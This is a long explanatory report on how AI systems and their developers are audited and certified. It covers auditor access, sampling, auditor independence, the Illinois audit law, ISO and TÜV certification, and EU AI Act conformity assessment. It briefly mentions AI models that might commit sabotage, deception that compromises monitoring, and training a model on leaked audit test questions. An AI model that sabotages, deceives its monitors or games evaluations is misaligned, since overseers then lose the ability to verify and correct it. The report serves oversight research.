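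Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to have much deeper access. For example, an auditor could test a model with its safeguards switched off to see how much harm it could do if they failed. Companies worry about leaks, so auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The arrangement should also protect the auditor's test questions, because a company that sees them could train its model to answer them.

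The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Querying the model may be enough to test whether an applicant's name affects a score. To check that a vendor deletes interview videos within 30 days, the auditor needs the vendor's storage records, and seeing the model's parameters would not help.

### What makes a system auditable

An auditor with permission to see everything may still find that nobody kept the necessary records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of AI systems to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout their lifecycle. Auditability requires data, decisions and processes that an auditor can find, open and trace.

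Suppose one employer stores every applicant's details and score, the software version, the cut-off used that day and the recruiter's decision. Another stores only the names on the shortlist. If a rejected applicant complains six months later, an auditor can reconstruct the decision at the first employer. At the second, the auditor can't even calculate a selection rate, because nobody knows how many people applied.

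Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency (information about a system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it works). A vendor could keep its model secret from the public and be unable to explain individual scores, yet still let an auditor run tests and read the logs. Transparency and explainability make an audit easier, however.

One account of the obstacles to auditing, which draws on a review by Li and Goel, describes four kinds. Some are technical, such as models too complex for anyone to follow. Others are organisational, since developers in a fast-moving industry often see documentation as slow and optional. Auditors also lack good methods. In a study with interviews of 35 auditors, Ojewale and colleagues found many tools but not enough support for holding anyone accountable. Finally, regulations often state abstract principles that are hard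 to test, and some of these principles conflict, as when openness threatens security.

Systems that keep learning are especially difficult to audit. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its release in 2016, after users fed it offensive material. An audit of its original training data could not have covered that material.

Verma and colleagues present the criminal risk score COMPAS as a failure of auditability because its maker kept the formula secret. Yet journalists compared the scores with later reoffending and published the error rates for each race. Auditability is therefore a matter of degree. Outsiders could audit COMPAS's results, but a defendant could not check how it had calculated a particular score.

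### Testing the evidence

An auditor can test the system directly or check tests that the company has already run. Lam and colleagues use the second approach for their hiring criteria. The employer submits documents, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion and asks for whatever is missing. The auditor then verifies the evidence, for instance by reading official messages or watching an analyst repeat a calculation, before reaching a final opinion.

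Lam and colleagues argue that having the company run the tests is efficient for companies with many systems, and that auditors who run their own tests may be too close to them to judge them impartially. But a company that runs the tests can choose the ones it expects to pass. Lam and colleagues concede that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. A sensible compromise is for the auditor to repeat some of the company's tests and add others the company has not seen.

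Auditors can rarely check every record, so they take samples. If a share *d* of a large set of records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 2% of an employer's records show the wrong decision, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing an error, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. But sampling can't reveal records that the employer has left out. If the employer removed every application to one branch office, the remaining records could all be correct. To detect the gap, the auditor would need a separate count, such as the number of applications that the job website forwarded.

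Brundage and colleagues consider completeness one of the main unsolved problems in auditing frontier developers. Someone could disable a safety feature or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and the documents the auditor receives might look the same.

### The finding and the report

The auditor then decides whether the system meets each criterion and gives an overall opinion. Financial auditors choose from four standard opinions, including a "disclaimer", in which the auditor explains why they are not giving an opinion. Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent. An auditor who can only say "pass" or "fail" may pass a tool because the data were too poor to reveal a problem. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

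In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for audit reports. Auditors should justify their methods, state their assumptions, acknowledge the limitations of their work and disclose six kinds of information about the audit. To see how often reports already disclose this information, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

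| Information | What it would include in a hiring audit | Average score of the 20 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Their expertise and previous work | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | The version, its purpose, and what would make the findings out of date | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | The metric, the data and how to interpret the result | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Whether they could see applicants' records, and how much time they had | 0.35 |
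| Integrity of the process | Who chose the auditors and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Whether another expert checked the work, and how to report a mistake | 1.10 |

None of the reports stated what would make its findings out of date. The lowest scores are for access and integrity, which readers need to judge whether a result with no problems found came from a thorough search. Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws and companies' own policies, only two required or recommended disclosing access and resources, and only eight did so for the integrity of the process.

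The 20 reports date from October 2023 to February 2025, and the developers themselves wrote many of them, so the scores don't describe independent audits in general. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a report that nobody had reviewed would get full marks for review if its writers said so and explained why.

### How much confidence an audit supports

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. A higher level means more confidence in the audit's finding. It doesn't mean the company is safer, since an auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are bad.

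| Level | What it requires | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of a system; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to internals; internal documents; interviews with staff | Negligence; a company's selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
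| 3: high | Years; full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks; tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At level 2, it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. A level 4 audit would be strong enough for rival countries to verify an agreement. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and $1 million or more for level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

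They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. The scale describes confidence in words, without error rates, so nobody can yet say how often a level 2 finding would be wrong.

They wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. By their account, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, assessments were voluntary and one-off, and hardly anyone examined how companies made decisions. They counted a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first level 1 audits. It covered Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate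 AI, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

A hospital buying a triage model could use the scale's main distinction without adopting the rest, by asking whether the auditor tested the model or only read the vendor's account of a test.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may worry that a harsh report will lose them the next contract. Lam and colleagues, who sell such audits themselves, describe how this can lead to opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its system. They acknowledge that an audit firm that sets itself strict independence rules may lose business to one that only meets the legal minimum.

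Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings against auditors depending on a few large clients. They recommend that payment never depend on the audit's result, that audit firms not sell consulting to the same client, and that people wait before moving between auditor and developer. In other industries, rules often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. This limit is hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few developers. For example, a firm with four equal clients would get 25% of its fees from each.

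None of these rules removes the basic conflict, so Brundage and colleagues also discuss other sources of money, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They do not recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate estimates of risk, since they pay when something goes wrong, but they mainly care about losses that lead to claims. A rejected applicant who never learns why she was rejected will not make a claim, so a public fund seems better suited to hiring.

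### Whether two auditors would agree

If two competent and honest auditors would reach different findings on the same system, a favourable report partly reflects luck in the choice of auditor. Under Lam and colleagues' criteria, auditors should usually agree on whether an employer has named someone responsible for bias, but they are more likely to differ on whether its risk assessment evaluates the risks "appropriately".

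Even calculations leave room for disagreement. New York's rules don't define "statistically significant," and, as Cen and Alur note, they let auditors exclude some periods if they disclose it. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the gap is 4.6 times its standard error, far above the usual threshold of about 2. If an auditor uses only one month's data, with 100 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the gap is 1.5 times its standard error, which is below the threshold.

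Two auditors could also draw opposite conclusions from that month's data. An auditor who presumes the tool is fair until the evidence shows otherwise would pass it. One who presumes it is unfair until the employer shows otherwise would fail it, because the data are also compatible with a gap of 20 percentage points. Cen and Alur compare the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in law. Whoever writes the audit criteria should choose the presumption, so that the result does not depend on the auditor.

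Brundage and colleagues list agreement between auditors among the measures of audit quality that they want funders to track. One way to measure it is to give two teams the same evidence and compare their findings, but the simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose each team checks 100 criteria and finds 10 failures, but only 4 of the failures are the same. The teams agree on 88 criteria, which sounds good. If each had picked its 10 failures at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

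kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

That is closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1).

In New York, the State Comptroller's staff found far more possible violations in the published hiring audits than the city's enforcement agency had found in the same audits. The gap gives some reason for concern, but this was not a controlled test, since the two offices may have differed in expertise and in how hard they looked. Even if two auditors agreed perfectly, their finding could still be wrong, because both could rely on the same flawed proxy.

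### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

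The audit tests compliance with one section of the Act, on a developer's "frontier AI framework" (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers must create, implement, publish and annually update this document, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill. The framework must cover how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, their cybersecurity and internal governance, third-party evaluations, and the risks of using their own models internally. According to the WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and has a right to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

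Each developer writes its own framework, so the auditor will largely be checking whether the developer kept its own promises. The bill's summary lists subjects that the framework must address, but no maximum level of risk. A developer that promises little might therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The word "substantially" also leaves room for auditors to disagree about how much a missed evaluation matters.

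The law will help hospitals, banks and job applicants only indirectly. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a biological weapon. A clean audit would not show whether a hiring tool built on the model is fair. Brundage and colleagues think that frontier models and the products built on them both need audits, and that a product audit is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

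It is also uncertain who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law calls for a profession that does not exist. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. Developers and auditors have about 18 months from the law's signing to prepare, which is enough time to train more people but not to build the experience that financial auditors have.

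### Follow-up and monitoring

The five steps of the criterion audit end with a report and a certificate, so someone has to arrange follow-up separately. If an auditor finds that a vendor's tool gives lower scores to résumés with career breaks, the vendor should fix the tool by an agreed date. The auditor should then repeat the original test and check that the change has not made other scores worse.

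A system that passes an audit can change the following week. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking the things that change faster more often. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each new model when the company releases it, and use software to monitor settings and outputs continuously.

Monitoring adds evidence from ordinary use and can reveal a change long before the next audit. Suppose a triage model normally flags 170 of every 1,000 patients. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 25, so if the model flags 250 of the next 1,000, something has probably changed. The count doesn't identify the cause, so someone has to find out whether the vendor updated the model, a nurse changed a setting, or the patients really are sicker.

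## What certificates attest and how long they stay true

A hospital can monitor a triage model it already uses, but before buying one it has no results of its own, so it may ask the vendor for a certificate. One AI certificate may cover how the vendor manages its work, and another how a particular system performs in a particular use. In the European Union (EU), many AI systems will also need a CE marking, which means that they conform to the law, though often only the provider will have checked this.

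### Certifying an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation controls its AI. To qualify, a company writes an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, and audits itself. It also goes through a list of 38 controls and justifies each one that it leaves out. Certification then follows the usual pattern for management systems:

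1. Auditors from a certification body read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready.
2. They interview staff and inspect records to see whether the company follows its own procedures.
3. The company corrects any serious failures, and the certification body issues a certificate, normally for three years.
4. Auditors return at least once a year to check part of the system, and repeat the full audit before the certificate expires.

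A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certification bodies. It dates only from 2025, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum for accuracy, fairness or any other measure of performance. Suppose a vendor tests its sepsis model every quarter, finds that it misses two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and records a reasoned decision to accept this. An auditor can ask whether the decision followed the vendor's procedure, but the standard doesn't set a minimum sensitivity. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's offices or products, so a buyer should read its scope.

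### Certifying one system

TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, certifies individual AI systems under a scheme called TRUSTED AI. It developed the scheme with a software research centre in Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, and the three own a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI. According to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the scheme's operators, a company starts with a review of where it stands and what is missing, then the system undergoes technical inspections, and TÜV AUSTRIA decides on the certificate. The assessors look at performance figures, robustness, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. They check for evidence that the system has the quality required for its defined use, so a certificate for a model that triages adults would not cover triaging children.

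The press release gives no pass marks or period of validity. In 2023, Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter, three researchers with links to the scheme's founders, explained how assessors could set a pass mark. They called for a definition of the system's use that is precise enough to draw random cases from, a minimum performance that reflects the risk, and a test on an independent random sample.

An observed sensitivity is stronger evidence when it comes from a larger sample. If the minimum sensitivity is 0.80 and a model flags 85 of 100 patients with sepsis, the result is weak evidence that the model exceeds the minimum, because a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.80 would do at least that well about 13% of the time. If it flags 170 of 200, the observed sensitivity is still 0.85, but that probability falls below 5%. At a hospital where 1% of arrivals develop sepsis, finding 200 cases would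 mean following about 20,000 patients.

A hospital can learn much more of what it wants to know from this approach than from an audit of the vendor's management. However, TÜV AUSTRIA part-owns the company that helps clients prepare for its certificate, so a hospital has reason to ask who did the tests and whether the same people had advised the vendor.

The IEEE Standards Association, part of a professional organisation for engineers, runs another certification programme. Its *IEEE CertifIAEd™* page lists the four parts of the programme's ethical framework: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Accuracy and safety are not among them, so a model could do well on all four and still miss most patients with sepsis. The programme certifies people as well as products, so a vendor that mentions it might have only a certified employee.

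### Legal conformity in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. These are AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform the organisations that use the system, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must demonstrate all this through a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale.

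For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and enters the system in an EU database. An authority may ask for the documentation later and can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In other cases, the provider must have the system examined by a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to do this. The table shows the assessment routes in the Act as adopted in 2024, with the dates now in force.

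| System | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Model that scores consumers' creditworthiness | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| System that identifies people by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device | Usually a notified body, under the medical device rules | 2 August 2028 |

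A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a stand-alone system and five for a regulated product, and the body can renew it after a new assessment. Sokolov and colleagues' example of a certificate for composite scores lasts only ninety days. The provider's own declaration doesn't expire, but the provider must keep it up to date.

Self-assessment is inexpensive, and the provider knows its system best. But it leaves hiring and lending with the weakest outside check, and applicants there don't choose the software. Under the definition used here, the CE marking on a self-assessed hiring tool is not a certificate, because no third party has assessed the tool.

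### Dates and missing standards

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for regulated products from August 2027. Official standards were supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into engineering practice by then. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the delays. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

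In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules until some months after it had confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late standards and delays in setting up national conformity assessment as reasons for the postponement. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law also allows the Commission to limit the Act's requirements for a product if existing product law protects people equally well, so the duties of medical device makers may still change.

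Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the rules will now apply whether or not the standards are ready. CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up by allowing an AI standard, as an exceptional measure, to skip its final vote if an earlier consultation has a positive result. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), when a standard skips the vote, the committee deals with comments from the consultation in the next version. The first version may therefore contain faults that experts have already pointed out.

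EN 18286, the first of the requested standards, came out in July 2026 and covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life, and it applies to every sector. The Commission reviews each standard before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal (European Commission's *General FAQ*). The reference for EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Authorities now presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the Act's quality management requirement, but the presumption doesn't cover accuracy, bias or any other requirement.

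The other requested standards were still in development in October. Drafts exist on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. Outsiders find it hard to follow the drafting, even though the committees decide much of what the law will mean in practice. On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

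A company can't use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of EN 18286. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the international standard addresses risks to the organisation, while the European one addresses risks to people outside it. For example, a hiring vendor could regard unfair rejections as a small risk to itself if few applicants sue. This contrast is slightly overstated, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society. But the committee drafting the European standards has stated that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover all of the EU AI Act's quality management requirements.

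### Who sets the metrics and thresholds

The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without naming a metric or a threshold. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that "accuracy" here means how well the system performs its task, not the share of correct answers. The provider has to list its metrics, justify them, and report the expected accuracy both overall and for the groups of people it intends the system to be used on.

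Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices the provider must make: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. None of these choices is purely technical. For example, a provider that judges a skin cancer app by its share of correct answers has decided that missing a melanoma is no worse than raising a false alarm about a harmless mole. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to describe how to select, measure and document metrics, but to leave the four choices to providers and, in the end, to the authorities that enforce the Act.

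Researchers disagree about whether standards should leave thresholds to providers. *Lost in Vagueness*, a 2025 paper on robustness, argues that standards should set clear requirements but let providers select the relevant tests, metrics and thresholds. It also cites the Commission's research centre, which wants a small number of general requirements and sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, agree that a general standard can't set thresholds, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. But they want additional standards to set thresholds for each sector. A standard for clinical triage could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated base rates, and a standard for railways could use the same tests with different limits.

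The second proposal would make the CE marking much more informative. If providers choose their own thresholds, one triage model might carry the marking with a minimum sensitivity of 0.70 and another with 0.90. A buyer would have to read the documentation to notice the difference. Sector standards would let buyers compare the two models fairly, and shared test methods would let one laboratory work for several industries. Neither would make a triage model comparable with a credit model.

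Bisconti and Galisai also address the practical problem that many AI systems give different outputs when certifiers repeat a test. They argue that a second laboratory should find the measured properties within stated limits, even if individual outputs differ. For example, two laboratories might both find a sensitivity between 0.83 and 0.87 although the model flagged slightly different patients. They suggest that providers supply a test environment that others can rerun, and that laboratories report how much the results vary.

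### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A certificate describes one version of a system in one setting. Under the EU AI Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Planned changes are exempt, much as they are under the FDA's change control plans. A hospital that makes a substantial modification to someone else's system takes on the provider's duties.

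Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, shows how hard this rule is to apply. In his example, a company sells a certified triage model to twelve healthcare institutions. A respiratory disease outbreak then brings one hospital many more elderly patients than the model's developers expected. The company retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints to reduce age disparities. It also adds explanations of what would have given a low-priority patient high priority, such as being ten years older with an illness-severity score below four. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable, and the company insists it is still the same system, but many doctors think it has become a new one that needs a full assessment.

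Ferrario treats this as a question about identity, like the old puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its owner has replaced every plank. He describes an AI system by three things:

- its function, such as sorting patients by urgency;
- its trustworthiness profile, meaning the list of requirements it has to meet in its setting;
- its trustworthiness level, a summary of how well it meets them at a given time.

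The system counts as the same system as long as all three stay the same. In the triage example, the new fairness constraints and explanations change the profile, so the system counts as new unless the company declared these changes beforehand.

To determine the level, the provider would declare a rule that converts several measurements into a few steps. Suppose the rule for a triage model uses accuracy and a safety score, both from 0 to 1:

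| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| High | Both scores are at least 0.90 |
| Medium | Both are at least 0.80, but at least one is below 0.90 |
| Low | At least one is below 0.80 |

If safety stays at 0.95 and accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.91, the level remains high and the provider doesn't have to act. If accuracy then falls to 0.89, the level drops to medium and the provider has to consider a new assessment. Ferrario prefers this to reacting to every small change, which would cause many unnecessary assessments. The provider would have to explain the rule, its weights and its data during the first assessment, so it couldn't choose a convenient rule after an update.

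The proposal has an advantage over the Act's definition, which concerns changes to the system. The outbreak could make a model worse without anyone changing the software, and measuring the model's performance would reveal this. The Act relies on the provider's monitoring to discover such problems, but doesn't specify how far performance may fall.

Ferrario's proposal also has several problems. In the example, the largest fall, from 0.97 to 0.91, has no consequences, while a much smaller one triggers a review. Read literally, his test would also count a system as new if it improved from medium to high, and providers should not face a full assessment merely for improving. He also thinks a temporary decline in one property could be tolerable if the others remain high. But the Act applies its requirements separately, so a system that no longer met the robustness requirement would break the law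 however accurate it was. As with other composite scores, it would be safer to set a minimum for each property before combining them. The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario has not tested it on a real system.

If the model causes a serious incident at one hospital, the authorities have to decide whether the other eleven institutions are using the same system and need the same correction. Ferrario finds that the Act has no rule for this when the system is stand-alone. His approach applies here too, and it treats two installations as the same system only if their function, profile and current level all match. Epic's sepsis model performed poorly in Michigan, which supports this strictness. But each hospital would need to measure its own level, and some could not afford to.

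An AI system already on the market when the new rules begin to apply doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, such a change makes the system subject to all the high-risk requirements, including conformity assessment. A vendor that knows its old hiring tool is flawed may therefore save money by not fixing it. Authorities could weaken this incentive by stating which repairs they would not treat as significant changes.

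### What labels do to trust

Certificates often reach the public as a label or seal. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and co-authors interviewed 12 people about such labels and surveyed 302 others. In the survey, a label increased trust in AI systems and willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about a model's performance.

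Later evidence is less favourable to labels. Magdalena Wischnewski and co-authors reported in 2024 that seals generally did not affect participants' trust in an AI system, but did raise it among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The two studies used different labels and scenarios, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a new seal from an unknown company will do little to increase trust.

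Both studies measured perceived trustworthiness. Whether people are right to trust a labelled system depends on how well the certifier separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose 50 of 100 hiring tools are sound, and a certifier passes 90% of the sound tools and 60% of the unsound ones. It will label 45 sound tools and 30 unsound ones, so a labelled tool has a 60% chance of being sound, compared with 50% for a tool picked at random. If the certifier passed only 10% of the unsound tools, the chance would be 90%, but applicants would see the same label. None of the schemes described above appears to publish such figures.

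Governments are also concerned about the quality of certifiers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap identified the main weaknesses as uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about the systems under review, and too little innovation in methods. The government planned to bring experts together to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI, but it left office in 2026, so these plans may change. The growth forecast is not evidence that assurance works, because demand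 for certificates can grow even if they are inaccurate.

### Whether certified systems fail less often

No published study seems to have tested whether certified AI systems fail less often than similar systems without a certificate. Such a study would be difficult because system-level certificates are still rare and companies don't report most failures. Careful companies may also be more likely to seek certification, so a lower failure rate among certified systems might be due to that care rather than the certificate.

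Experience with other products shows that certification can mislead buyers. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Edelman studied websites with privacy and trust seals. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He concluded that easily obtained seals attract the companies that most need to improve their image. The seal of a competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements had some positive value, so strict entry requirements matter more than a well-known logo.

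A certifier that concentrates on a company's management can miss problems with its products. The German company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant manufacturer, under the EU's medical device rules. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this during inspections, which it knew about in advance. French authorities stopped the sales in 2010. EU rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to the makers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years. An AI provider could similarly deceive an auditor by presenting one version of a model for assessment and selling another. To detect this, the auditor would have to test the version that customers use.

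The AI Act could eventually provide better evidence, because it requires providers to register most stand-alone high-risk systems and to report serious incidents. Researchers could compare hiring tools that went through conformity assessment with older ones that are exempt. But providers of exempt tools don't have to report incidents under the Act, so someone else would have to count both groups' failures in the same way.
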